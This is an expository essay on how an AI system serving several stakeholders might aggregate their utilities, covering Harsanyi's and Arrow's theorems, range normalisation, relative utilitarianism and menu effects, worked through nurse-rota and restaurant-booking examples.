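# Adding up stakeholders' utilities for an AI system: normalisation, changing options and unbounded utilities

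## Why adding people's utilities needs a common scale

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into a single ranking of the available options. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, developed around voters, committees and governments, but an AI system that acts for more than one person faces the same problem. Its stakeholders, the people whose preferences it has to take into account, will often disagree. One old answer is to represent each stakeholder's preferences by numbers, called utilities, and choose the option with the largest total. But each person's utilities come in a unit with no fixed relation to anyone else's, so somebody has to put them on a common scale before adding them.

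Suppose an AI system draws up the rota for a small clinic. Each plan assigns each of two nurses, Mara and Idris, a day, evening or night shift. Both like the day shift best and the night shift least, but Mara likes evenings nearly as much as days, while Idris likes them not much more than nights. The nine possible plans make up the *setting*, which is all the options that could arise in this kind of decision. This week the clinic needs one nurse by day and one in the evening, so the system has only two plans on its *menu*, the options it can choose now. Plan A gives Mara the day shift and Idris the evening, and Plan B does the reverse.

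Plan B looks better, because Mara gives up little by working the evening. Most of the difficulty lies in that word "little".

### Building a utility function from gambles

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from a person's choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method with fruit, but it also works for shifts. Mara's worst shift, the night, is assigned 0, and her best, the day, is assigned 1. She then chooses between a certain evening shift and a gamble that gives her a day shift with probability p and a night shift otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is close to 1 and the evening shift if p is close to 0. At some probability in between, she is indifferent. If that probability is 0.8, her utility for an evening shift is 0.8. Idris is indifferent when the probability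 of a day shift is 0.3, so his utility for an evening shift is 0.3.

The construction needs preferences that satisfy four axioms. A person can compare any two gambles (completeness) and orders them without cycles (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two gambles does not change which of them the person prefers (independence). And however good or bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it does not reverse the person's preference between two other gambles (continuity). People's actual choices often break these axioms, so the utility function an AI system works with is an idealisation.

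Given the axioms, the utility of a gamble equals its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Mara works a day or an evening shift. She is indifferent between the evening shift and a gamble with an 80% chance of a day shift and a 20% chance of a night shift, so that gamble can replace the evening shift. The toss then gives her a day shift with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and a night shift otherwise. Its utility is therefore 0.9, midway between the day shift's utility of 1 and the evening shift's 0.8.

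The numbers given to the endpoints are arbitrary. Suppose the clinic introduces a paid day off, which Mara prefers to any shift, and she is indifferent between a day shift for certain and an even chance of the day off or a night shift. On her existing scale the day off gets the number 2. If we label the day off 1 instead, the day shift drops to 0.5 and the evening to 0.4, but the numbers still record the same preferences. In general, if u is a utility function for someone, so is a·u + b for any positive a and any b. This change is called a positive affine transformation, or *rescaling* for short. Rescaling changes no preference because a positive multiplier keeps the outcomes in the same order. It also keeps gambles in the same order, because the average of the rescaled numbers is the rescaled average. A utility function can also be *unbounded*, meaning that its values go beyond every finite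 limit, upwards or downwards.

### What rescaling does to a sum

Adding utilities is much more sensitive to changes of scale. With both nurses on a scale from 0 for the night shift to 1 for the day shift, plan B wins, but multiplying Mara's numbers by ten makes plan A win instead.

| | Mara | Idris | Sum | Sum with Mara's numbers × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A (Mara day, Idris evening) | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
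| Plan B (Mara evening, Idris day) | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 9 |

Multiplying Mara's numbers by anything above 3.5 reverses the result, even though her preferences haven't changed. Adding a constant to her numbers doesn't affect the result, because both totals go up by the same amount. The sum therefore needs a common unit for differences in utility, to compare the step from evening to day for Mara with the same step for Idris.

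The nurses' choices don't supply a common scale. As Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob. In the clinic, to say that Mara gives up little is to compare 0.2 of her utility gap between night and day with 0.7 of Idris's. That comparison favours plan B only if Mara's gap is less than three and a half times Idris's, and we can't learn whether it is from the gambles either nurse accepts or refuses.

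### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

Why add at all, if the result is so fragile? The best-known reason is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give an exact modern version. It concerns a finite set of outcomes and all gambles over them, and it has these premises:

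- Every individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- The social ranking, the one that the AI system would act on, satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the social ranking; if in addition someone strictly prefers it, the social ranking puts it strictly higher (Strong Pareto).
- For each person there is some pair of gambles about which that person alone is not indifferent (Independent Prospects).

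Harsanyi relied on the last premise without stating it, and his own Pareto condition covered only cases where everyone is indifferent. From the four together it follows that the social ranking has a utility function of the form

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where each u is an individual's utility function and the weights w are positive. Once someone has picked the utility functions, the social ranking determines the weights. Without Independent Prospects the weights may be negative and are no longer unique.

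The clinic example is small enough that we can go through the proof, following Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's steps. We set the social scale at 1 for the plan that gives both nurses the day and 0 for the plan that gives both the night, and we call the social utility of giving both the evening x. We then compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both nurses the evening and tails gives both the night. In the second, heads gives Mara the evening and Idris the night, and tails does the opposite. Each nurse has the same even chance of evening or night in both tosses, so by Pareto the tosses are equally good. The first toss has a social utility of 0.5x.

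One outcome of the second toss puts Mara on the evening and Idris on the night. Mara is indifferent between her evening and an 80% chance of a day shift, and Idris works the night either way. By Pareto, this plan is therefore exactly as good as an 80% chance of "Mara day, Idris night" and a 20% chance that both work nights. If w is the social utility of "Mara day, Idris night", the plan is worth 0.8w. By the same reasoning, the mirror-image plan is worth 0.3v, where v is the social utility of "Mara night, Idris day". The second toss is worth 0.5(0.8w + 0.3v), so x = 0.8w + 0.3v, a weighted sum of the two nurses' utilities.

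The same argument applied to the plan with both nurses on days gives w + v = 1, but the premises don't determine w and v any further. Plan B wins if the weights are 0.5 each, and plan A wins if Mara's is 0.9 and Idris's is 0.1. Both social rankings are rational and respect unanimity. As Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, an unweighted sum represents the social ranking only if the right utility function is chosen for each person, and an arbitrary different choice will generally get the ranking wrong. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi against several critics but also get only as far as a weighted sum.

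Insisting that everyone count equally does not remove the need for a common scale, because "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has fixed the numbers that the weights multiply. Multiplying Mara's numbers by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the social ranking unchanged.

The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It describes normalising and then adding as the obvious method, and warns that any alternative risks a choice that is worse for everyone. Some commenters disputed the theorem's premises. One imagined two agents, one of whom wants the universe full of paperclips and the other full of staples, each with a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Only a lottery leaves neither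 worse off in expectation than fighting would, yet an AI system that follows expected utility theory can never rank a lottery above both of its possible outcomes. That is a fair objection to the second premise. When a commenter brought up the utility monster, a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, the reply was to multiply its utility function by a small coefficient. Harsanyi's theorem permits a large coefficient as well as a small one, so it doesn't settle how much weight the monster should get.

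A *normalisation* rule provides a common scale by picking one representative of each person's utility function, so that the functions can be added. Most rules depend on how a person's utilities are spread over a collection of options, the *reference set*, which may be the menu, the setting or something else. *Range normalisation* assigns 0 to each person's worst option in the reference set and 1 to the best, and *relative utilitarianism* ranks options by the sum of the resulting utilities. *Variance normalisation* gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average.

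### Arrow's theorem and two kinds of independence

A rule that uses only people's rankings needs no scale, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no such rule can meet five conditions together when there are three or more options and a finite number of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions. The rule must handle any coherent individual preferences, and its output must be an ordering, never a cycle. It must respect unanimous preferences, and no one person's strict preferences may always prevail. The social comparison of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two.

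The last condition combines two separate demands. Arrow stated one explicitly as *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which requires that the social ranking of a menu ignore preferences over options outside it. He left the other implicit by assuming a single social ordering for every menu. This is *menu independence*, which requires that removing options from the menu leave the social ranking of the rest unchanged. Arrow illustrated IIA with a case that was really about removing an option, and the two have been easy to confuse ever since.

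The Borda count, a simple points system, can satisfy IIA while violating menu independence. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose two stakeholders rank x above y above z, two rank z above x above y, and three rank y above z above x. Then y wins with 8 points, ahead of z with 7 and x with 6. If z becomes unavailable and the system recounts with only x and y, x beats y by four votes to three. Each count satisfies IIA because it uses only preferences over the options on the menu, but menu independence fails because removing z changes the winner from y to x.

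Suppose instead that the system calculates the scores once, over the whole setting, and keeps that ranking for every menu. Then y stays ahead of x when z is removed. But if the three stakeholders who put y first come to like z less, so that each now ranks it below x, the score of x rises to 9 and x overtakes y, even though z is not on offer. The method satisfies menu independence but violates IIA, because the ranking of x and y has changed without anyone changing their mind about the two.

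Deriving utilities from gambles does not avoid this problem as long as each person's scale remains arbitrary. With only two options on the menu, Mara's utilities show only which one she prefers, because their unit and zero point carry no information. The strength of her preference can be measured only by comparison with a third option. A normalised sum that respects unanimity, lets no one dictate and accepts any preferences must therefore violate IIA or menu independence, depending on the choice of reference set.

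### Three claims for a normalisation

How much such a violation matters depends on what the normalised numbers are for. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three purposes in their article on statistical normalisation. Much disagreement about particular methods comes from confusing these purposes.

If a normalisation measured how strongly people feel, its result for two shifts should not depend on which other shifts are available this week. Normalised over the whole setting, Mara's preference for a day over an evening is weaker than Idris's, 0.2 against 0.7. But when utilities are range-normalised over this week's menu, each nurse has one plan at 0 and one at 1, so the two preferences come out equally strong and the plans tie. These two results cannot both be correct measurements of how strongly the nurses feel.

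An older doubt, which Fleurbaey and Mongin trace to the economist Amartya Sen, is that numbers derived from gambles need not measure welfare. Mara's 0.8 may reflect her dislike of risk more than her liking for evenings. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a quantitative meaning precise enough for us to say that gamble-based utility fails to measure it. Even if she is right, her argument concerns the spacing of outcomes within one person's life, so it doesn't help us compare Mara's utilities with Idris's.

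A different claim is that a normalisation treats people *fairly*, whatever they feel. Even if Idris minds night shifts a hundred times as much as Mara does, one may refuse to give him a hundred times the influence over the rota. Karni and Weymark come close to this position. They measure strength of preference by differences on the 0-to-1 scale, but they describe using it to compare people as a normative judgement, one that treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. Evidence about feelings cannot refute this kind of claim. The drawback is that a nurse whom night work makes ill gets the same range, from 0 to 1, as a nurse who would merely rather be at home.

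The least ambitious claim is that a normalisation is a *convention* for reaching agreement. Even if there is no fact about how Mara's utilities compare with Idris's, the clinic still needs a rota. Range voting, in which everyone scores the options on the same fixed scale and the highest total wins, makes sense as a convention without any theory of what a point is worth. A convention should be judged by whether the stakeholders would accept it before knowing which plans it would favour.

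## Scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 and adding

Range normalisation turns each person's utility function into a set of scores. If u is any utility function for the person, the score of option x is

score(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u),

where min u and max u are the person's lowest and highest utilities in the reference set. Relative utilitarianism adds everyone's scores and ranks the options by their totals. Every utility function that represents the person's preferences gives the same scores, because putting a·u + b in place of u multiplies the numerator and the denominator by a, and b drops out of both. As with Mara's 0.8 for an evening shift, a score is also the chance of the best option, with the worst one otherwise, that the person finds exactly as good.

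The formula fails for someone who is indifferent among all options, because it divides by zero. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives such a person a score of 0 for every option. Any other constant would rank the options the same way, since it would change every total by the same amount.

Suppose the clinic's system also has to decide who works at weekends. A third nurse, Tova, has joined Mara and Idris, and there are three options: the nurses take turns, volunteers do it for extra pay, or the clinic hires agency staff. The nurses report their utilities on whatever scales they like. The table shows the utilities they report, with the scores in brackets.

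| | Mara | Idris | Tova | Sum of reported numbers | Sum of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking turns | 10 (0) | 600 (1) | 0 (0) | 610 | 1 |
| Volunteers | 50 (1) | 200 (0) | 10 (1) | 260 | 2 |
| Agency staff | 38 (0.7) | 560 (0.9) | 5 (0.5) | 603 | 2.1 |

Taking turns wins on the reported numbers only because Idris happened to use large ones. On the 0-to-1 scores, agency staff win, although they are nobody's first choice and both Mara and Tova prefer volunteers. Volunteers would beat agency staff in a majority vote between the two. They would also win under relative utilitarianism if the reference set held only those two options, because each nurse would then score their preferred option 1 and the other 0.

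The method is close to range voting on a scale from 0 to 1. If voters score the options in proportion to their utilities and use both ends of the scale, the totals are identical. But a range voter can decide how much of the scale to use. If Tova doesn't much mind who works at weekends, she can score the options 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Normalisation stretches her scores to 0, 1 and 0.5.

### From Arrow's conditions to equal weights

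Relative utilitarianism violates IIA. Suppose Idris grows fonder of taking turns, his best option, and his number for it rises from 600 to 680. His score for agency staff then falls from 0.9 to 0.75, which brings their total down to 1.95, just below the 2 for volunteers. The ranking of the two has flipped and Idris gets volunteers, his worst option, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The ranking would flip even if taking turns were not available.

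In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) treat violations of IIA as unavoidable for any rule that responds to strength of preference, since that strength shows only in comparisons with other options. They therefore weaken Arrow's conditions and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker set. The main requirement they remove from IIA is that social preferences ignore the strength of individual preferences. Peitler and Schlag (2023) also bring in menu independence.

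The rule takes any combination of individual preferences over lotteries and returns a social preference over the same lotteries. All of these preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Two of the conditions on the rule are anonymity and a very weak form of monotonicity. Anonymity requires that the social preference does not depend on who holds which preferences. Monotonicity requires society's preferences to move in the same direction as individuals' preferences.

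Continuity requires that small changes in individual preferences have small effects, but the ranking under relative utilitarianism can change abruptly. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives an example with three options. One person's scores are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. For any positive ε, the middle option wins with a total of 1 + 0.5ε, but at ε = 0 all three options tie. Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1985 that no anonymous rule that respects unanimity can avoid every abrupt change of this sort, so Dhillon and Mertens had to use a more intricate definition of continuity.

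The condition that replaces IIA is *independence of redundant alternatives*. An option is redundant if everyone finds it just as good as some lottery over the other options. Suppose the clinic considers a fourth plan, with volunteers in odd months and agency staff in even ones, and each nurse finds it just as good as a coin toss between volunteers and agency staff. If the nurses change their minds about this plan, but each still finds it just as good as some lottery over the original three, the ranking of those three must stay the same. Relative utilitarianism meets the condition because a lottery is never better than its best outcome or worse than its worst, so a redundant option can't move either end of anyone's scale. Taking turns is not redundant, because Idris finds it better than any lottery over volunteers and agency staff.

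In an example from Brandl, one person gives the options f, g and h utilities of 1, 0 and α, and another gives them 0, 1 and α. IIA requires the same social ranking for every α between 0 and 1, since neither person's order of the options changes. But it seems reasonable to rank h last when α is close to 0 and first when it is close to 1. The weaker condition, independence of redundant alternatives, allows this, and relative utilitarianism ranks h this way because its total is 2α, while f and g each total 1.

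Börgers and Choo give a shorter proof, from closely related axioms, that the weights must be equal. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum, with each person's utilities scaled from 0 to 1. Harsanyi's premises allow the weights to depend on everybody's preferences, so a social planner could give little weight to people with "bad taste", or extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's. The proof removes this freedom by restricting the rate at which the planner trades one person's scaled utility against another's, which is the ratio of their weights.

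Separability requires the trade-off rate between two people to depend only on those two people's preferences. Suppose that only Mara's preferences change. The ratio of her weight to Idris's changes by some factor, which can't depend on Tova's preferences. The ratio of her weight to Tova's changes by the same factor, because the ratio between Idris's and Tova's weights doesn't change. So the factor can't depend on Idris's preferences either, and must depend only on Mara's old and new preferences. Each person's weight is therefore a function of only their own preferences. This argument would not work with only two people.

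Invariance is Börgers and Choo's version of the redundancy condition. If everyone except Mara is indifferent among options a, b and c, and Mara ranks b between the other two, then b is redundant. If Mara changes her mind about b alone, and still ranks it between a and c, her trade-off rates with the other nurses must not change. We can turn any preferences of Mara's into any others by changing her utility for one option at a time in this way. For instance, to demote her favourite, we first raise another option's utility to 1 and then lower the old favourite's. Separability lets us pick convenient preferences for the other nurses at each step. Mara's weight stays the same at every step, so it doesn't depend on her preferences.

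At this point the weights are constants, though they could still be 2 for Mara and 1 for Idris. Anonymity makes them equal.

Of these axioms, invariance singles out the 0-to-1 scale. Variance normalisation also treats people symmetrically, but when Mara changes her mind about a redundant option, the variance of her utilities changes, and so does her weight. If opinions about redundant options should count, the proof gives no reason to prefer the 0-to-1 scale. Dhillon and Mertens disregard these opinions because a redundant option adds no combination of expected utilities that society couldn't already reach. That is convincing if such combinations are all that matters.

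Börgers and Choo's theorem doesn't cover every case. It requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, the latter for purely mathematical reasons. It also excludes some combinations of preferences, and Börgers and Choo leave open whether a natural set of axioms would work for every combination. For example, if two nurses have identical preferences, they never disagree, so the planner's choices can't show how much one counts relative to the other. Exactly opposed preferences cause a related problem. If Idris's score is always 1 minus Mara's, a sum with weight w for Mara and v for Idris equals (w − v) times Mara's score, plus a constant. If the weights are equal, the two preferences cancel out. If w is larger than v by any amount, the combined preference is the same as Mara's, so with only the two of them, nobody could work out the ratio of w to v from the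 planner's choices.

An AI system with many users will have some who share the same preferences. Relative utilitarianism still gives an answer in that case, but the argument for equal weights doesn't cover it. Dhillon and Mertens's continuity axiom prevents a person's weight from depending on how many people share their preferences. According to Börgers and Choo, the other axioms would allow this, so without continuity ten nurses with the same preferences might count for less than ten times as much as one.

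Dhillon's earlier derivation of relative utilitarianism (1998) relied on an extended Pareto condition, under which if two separate groups each prefer x to y, the combined group must too. Börgers and Choo later found a counterexample to one of her results. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi offer a repair in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) for cases where everyone strictly prefers one particular lottery to another. Each person's weight then depends only on their own preferences. Adding anonymity and a weak form of IIA yields relative utilitarianism as one possible choice of weights.

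### Equal weights from equal strengths of preference

The proofs above compare what a rule does with different combinations of preferences. Karni and Weymark derive equal weights from a single combination, which is all that Harsanyi used. They add one condition, Impartiality, to his premises. It requires society to be indifferent between lotteries p and q when one person prefers p, another prefers q equally strongly, and everyone else is indifferent. The strength of a person's preference is the difference between their scores for the two lotteries on the 0-to-1 scale.

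In the rota example, Harsanyi's premises did not determine two social utilities, w for "Mara day, Idris night" and v for "Mara night, Idris day", except that w + v = 1. Mara's preference for the first arrangement and Idris's for the second both have a strength of 1, so impartiality makes w and v equal. Each is therefore 0.5, and plan B beats plan A by 0.9 to 0.65.

The general proof needs, for every two people, a choice in which one gains as much as the other loses. Independent Prospects makes this possible by guaranteeing each person a pair of lotteries between which only they have a preference. If Mara's preference is stronger than Idris's, we replace her better lottery with a mixture of her two lotteries until the strengths match. We then combine the pairs with even chances, so that switching from one combined lottery to the other helps Mara as much as it hurts Idris. Society is indifferent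 between the combined lotteries, so Mara's and Idris's utilities must have equal weight. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont had written that it appeared impossible to derive equal weights without a condition linking different combinations of preferences, but Karni and Weymark's proof does so.

But the proof doesn't determine the scale. If we measured strength on a scale that ran from 0 to 10 for Mara and from 0 to 1 for Idris, the same reasoning would give equal weights on that scale, and plan A would win. Karni and Weymark accept that their measure needs a justification, and they suggest three, all of which they call contentious: a difference in probability is a natural measure of strength; it is easy to calculate with; and if two people have equal and opposite claims about p and q, their claims about any two mixtures of p and q are also equal. These are reasons to use utilities derived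 from gambles rather than, say, their square roots, but not reasons to make Mara's range as long as Idris's. Karni and Weymark justify that step by following the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that the postulate of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle and not on scientific proof.

In a 1998 article, Karni compared levels of utility instead of differences. He assumed that any given probability of one's best outcome, with one's worst otherwise, is equally good for everyone. Each person in his framework can receive a separate lottery. If Mara has a 70% chance of her best outcome and Idris a 30% chance of his, society must be indifferent to swapping the two probabilities. This condition involves no claim about strength of preference, but the assumption about levels already treats everyone's best outcomes as equally good and everyone's worst outcomes as equally bad.

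Uzi Segal's *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000) instead keeps people's preferences fixed and varies the resources that society has to divide. The title suggests a political reading of the 0-to-1 scale. If people care only about their own share, the scores add up to 1 when one person gets everything, no matter who that person is.

### When people disagree about the facts

So far everyone has used the same probabilities. When beliefs differ too, it becomes doubtful whether we should respect even unanimous preferences. In an example adapted from Brandl, Mara and Idris work at the clinic and want the same week off. Under plan f, Mara gets it if the flu season starts early, and Idris gets it if the season starts late. Under plan g, they split the week. Mara is 90% sure of an early start and scores the split at 0.9. Idris is 90% sure of a late start and scores the split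 at 0.8. Using their own probabilities, each values plan f at 0.9, so Idris prefers it and Mara is indifferent. But they accept plan f only because each expects to get the week.

Mongin proved in 1995 that, unless everyone shares the same beliefs or the same utilities, a social ranking that follows expected utility can respect all such agreements only by copying one person's preferences. Brandl's rule avoids this problem by averaging people's probabilities and separately adding their 0-to-1 utilities. The split then has a value of 1.7, and plan f has a value of 1 because one nurse gets 1 and the other gets 0 whenever the flu arrives.

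The new axiom behind this rule is a restricted monotonicity condition. Suppose society is indifferent between two plans, and a person who was indifferent to everything comes to prefer one of them. If that person and society agree on the probabilities of the outcomes under each plan, society must then prefer that plan too. Brandl combines this with a redundancy condition, continuity, anonymity and two milder requirements: society is indifferent if everybody is, and no individual can impose their beliefs on it. Only belief-averaging with relative utilitarianism satisfies all these conditions. Oddly, the average leaves out the beliefs of people who are indifferent to everything, so an expert on flu with no preferences would have no influence on society's beliefs about flu.

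Unanimity can also fail because a system that accepts nearly optimal choices will sometimes go slightly against what everyone prefers. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that Harsanyi's theorem still holds approximately when these violations are small. Suppose that whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, the social utility of x is at most ε below that of y. The social utility function then lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities. If the social scale runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, each option's social utility is within 0.05 of its value in that sum. The bound is ε/2 because the error differs by at most ε between any two options, so adding a suitable constant keeps it between −ε/2 and ε/2. Like the exact theorem, this result leaves the weights open. Nascimento also notes that normalising individual utilities does not change which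 social utility functions count as approximately utilitarian.

### Should everyone's range count the same?

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman gives an argument for equal ranges that does not start from axioms about social choice. Suppose that how well off people are depends only on how far they get what they prefer. Two people who each have their best option then have everything they could want. Neither can be better off than the other, so the tops of their scales must match, and by the same reasoning so must the bottoms. Hausman found the rule's comparisons of welfare implausible, however, and instead of recommending it, he took this as a reason to reject the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences.

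His argument also needs a very large reference set, because getting the best shift on this week's rota is not the same as getting everything one could want. The argument therefore doesn't support a scale that runs only from the worst available plan to the best.

Amartya Sen objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that the choice of scale is arbitrary. We could just as well set each person's worst option at 0 and make their utilities over all the options add up to 1. This convention also treats people symmetrically, but it can pick a different winner. In the weekend example, it gives volunteers a total of 1.25 and agency staff 1.22, which reverses the result on the 0-to-1 scale. Aziz (2019) writes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that fixing the sum at 1 is the standard assumption in work on dividing goods among people who have only ranked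 them.

The redundancy condition gives a partial answer to Sen. Suppose the clinic lists the volunteer scheme twice, under two names, and every nurse is indifferent between the two entries. If each nurse's utilities must sum to 1, agency staff now win by 0.93 to 0.77, because listing Mara and Tova's favourite twice dilutes their influence. On the 0-to-1 scale, the duplicate changes nothing. This is a reason to prefer the 0-to-1 scale to fixing the sums, but it concerns how the options are listed, not how much each nurse has at stake.

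How much a person has at stake matters most when they care little about anything. Suppose this is true of Tova. In the version of the example where Idris has grown fonder of taking turns, volunteers beat agency staff by 2 to 1.95, and Tova's mild preference for volunteers, worth 0.5 after scaling, decides the result. If her scores counted half, agency staff would win by 1.7 to 1.5. If her preferences faded, she would keep full weight until they disappeared completely, and then she would have none.

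A defender can ask what "cares little" means, since Tova's choices between gambles don't show how much she cares. The objection can't be stated without other evidence, and if such evidence is admissible, the 0-to-1 scale discards it. Francis Edgeworth wanted to count just-noticeable increments of pleasure, and Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) are among those who have since built a utilitarian sum on just-noticeable differences. If Tova can barely tell her best option from her worst, few such steps separate them and she gets little weight. The same measure gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. Karni and Weymark doubt that such a rule has moral appeal, because it favours people with a larger capacity for well-being.

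Equal ranges also stop one person's extreme numbers from deciding everything, as Idris's did when the system added the nurses' reports directly. Aziz points out that if a system divides items by maximising the sum of reported utilities, a person who reports the highest number for every item gets them all. On the 0-to-1 scale, nobody can contribute more than 1 to the difference between two options, so a utility monster has no more influence than anyone else. I find this the most persuasive practical argument for some kind of limit, but it isn't an argument for equal ranges in particular, since making each person's utilities add up to 1 would also limit Idris's influence. People can also still gain by misreporting on the 0-to-1 scale. In the original example, Tova could get her volunteers by reporting that agency staff are as bad for her as taking turns.

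Protection against inflated reports is one of seven justifications that Aziz collects for normalised utilities. Some of the others concern fairness. If each voter has one unit of utility to spread over the options, everyone has an equal say, much as with one vote each. One may also care less about how much utility people get than about what share of their possible maximum they reach. Scale invariance, the requirement that the result not depend on the units people use, is a reason to normalise somehow but not to choose any particular scale. Another justification is that the numbers can be interpreted as probabilities that a person will like an item, which makes them comparable but fits only some problems. Aziz calls another justification "self-serving", namely that without normalisation, researchers have little hope of proving that a method gets reasonably close to the highest possible total.

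Aziz adds a justification of his own that requires no comparison between people. In the original weekend example, the volunteers option has a total score of 2, about 95% of the maximum of 2.1. So there is no other option under which every nurse, after a 5% cut to their score, would still do at least as well as under volunteers, and at least one would do better. If there were, 95% of that option's total would exceed 2, so its total would exceed the maximum of 2.1. The conclusion still holds if we multiply any nurse's scores by a positive number, because it compares each nurse's scores only with that nurse's other scores. This makes normalisation a reasonable way to check that an option is not wasteful. But it can't settle the clinic's weekend question, because for any two of the options, the nurses disagree about which is better.

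## How the ranking changes when options are added or removed

Suppose three friends, Ann, Ben and Cara, ask an AI assistant to choose a restaurant. The assistant uses relative utilitarianism, with the available restaurants as the reference set. Only restaurants X and Y have a free table. Ann prefers X, while Ben and Cara prefer Y. Each friend's preferred restaurant gets a score of 1 and the other gets 0, so Y wins by 2 to 1.

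Then a table comes free at Z, a steakhouse. Ben and Cara are vegetarians and would much rather go to X or Y. Ann likes Z as little as Y. All three rank Z below X, but adding it changes the scores.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X now wins by 2.8 to 2. The steakhouse, Z, is now at the bottom of Ben's and Cara's scales, which shrinks the gap between Y and X on each from 1 to 0.1. Ann's scale doesn't change, because Y was already at the bottom. With her scores fixed, X wins whenever Ben and Cara score it above 0.5, which happens if Z is more than twice as far below Y as X is. If Ann minded the steakhouse as much as the others do, her score for Y would rise to 0.9 and Y would still win, by 2.9 to 2.8.

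Ben and Cara disliked steak just as much before the table came free, which counts against the argument that adding the steakhouse shows how little they have at stake between X and Y.

### Two options make a majority vote

On any menu of two options, a person who prefers one scores it 1 and the other 0, however weak the preference, and a person who is indifferent scores both 0. Each option's total is therefore the number of people who prefer it, so relative utilitarianism scaled on the menu becomes a majority vote.

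Majority voting can produce a cycle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox. According to the encyclopedia, Arrow's theorem shows that the problem is not limited to one voting method.

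When all three options are available, the totals rank them without a cycle. Each option is one person's favourite and another's least favourite, so the scores for the middle places decide the ranking. If those scores are 0.9 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.2 for A, B wins with a total of 1.9. But if C becomes unavailable, A beats B by 2 to 1.

Using another scale doesn't prevent cycles if the system recalculates it for every set of options. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call such methods *narrow* and prove that all of them produce cycles. Their proof covers any method that gives everyone's utilities the same value of some statistical property, such as the range or the variance. With two options, that property depends only on the distance between the two utilities, so equalising it gives everyone with a preference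 the same distance, and the result is again a majority vote.

In their example, someone is unsure which of three moral theories is right and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The arithmetic is the same for ten stakeholders, of whom four rank C above B above A, three rank A above C above B, and three rank B above A above C. B beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4, which forms a cycle. None of these votes is close, so small changes in the numbers won't remove the cycle.

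### Deciding in sequence

An AI system that makes one decision after another can run into a cycle that a committee meeting once might never notice. Suppose the system compares two options at a time and carries the winner forward. With the three rotating rankings, if it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A and C, the final winner is B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the comparisons chooses the outcome.

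The system can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose A is the current arrangement and every change takes each person an hour of work, which is too little to affect anyone's preference between two arrangements. The system replaces A with C, then C with B, then B with A, each time with majority support. A is back in place and everyone has lost three hours. No step went against a unanimous preference, but all three people would rather have kept A from the start.

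Even without a cycle, the system's choice can change before it carries out its plan. At first, all three restaurants have a table and the assistant chooses X. The steakhouse then fills up before the assistant can book, so the assistant recalculates and books Y instead. Nobody's tastes have changed, and the friends have lost only an option that none of them wanted.

The system can avoid some of these ranking changes by planning ahead. It can treat whole sequences of decisions as its options and scale everyone's utilities once, over all the sequences. But it must then keep that scale as options drop out over time, so it is no longer scaling utilities to the options currently available.

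### Who controls the menu

Ann can get her restaurant without misreporting her tastes by asking the assistant to consider the steakhouse. She only needs an option that the others find terrible and that she finds no worse than Y. If the assistant searches for restaurants itself, the winner may depend on which bad ones it happens to list.

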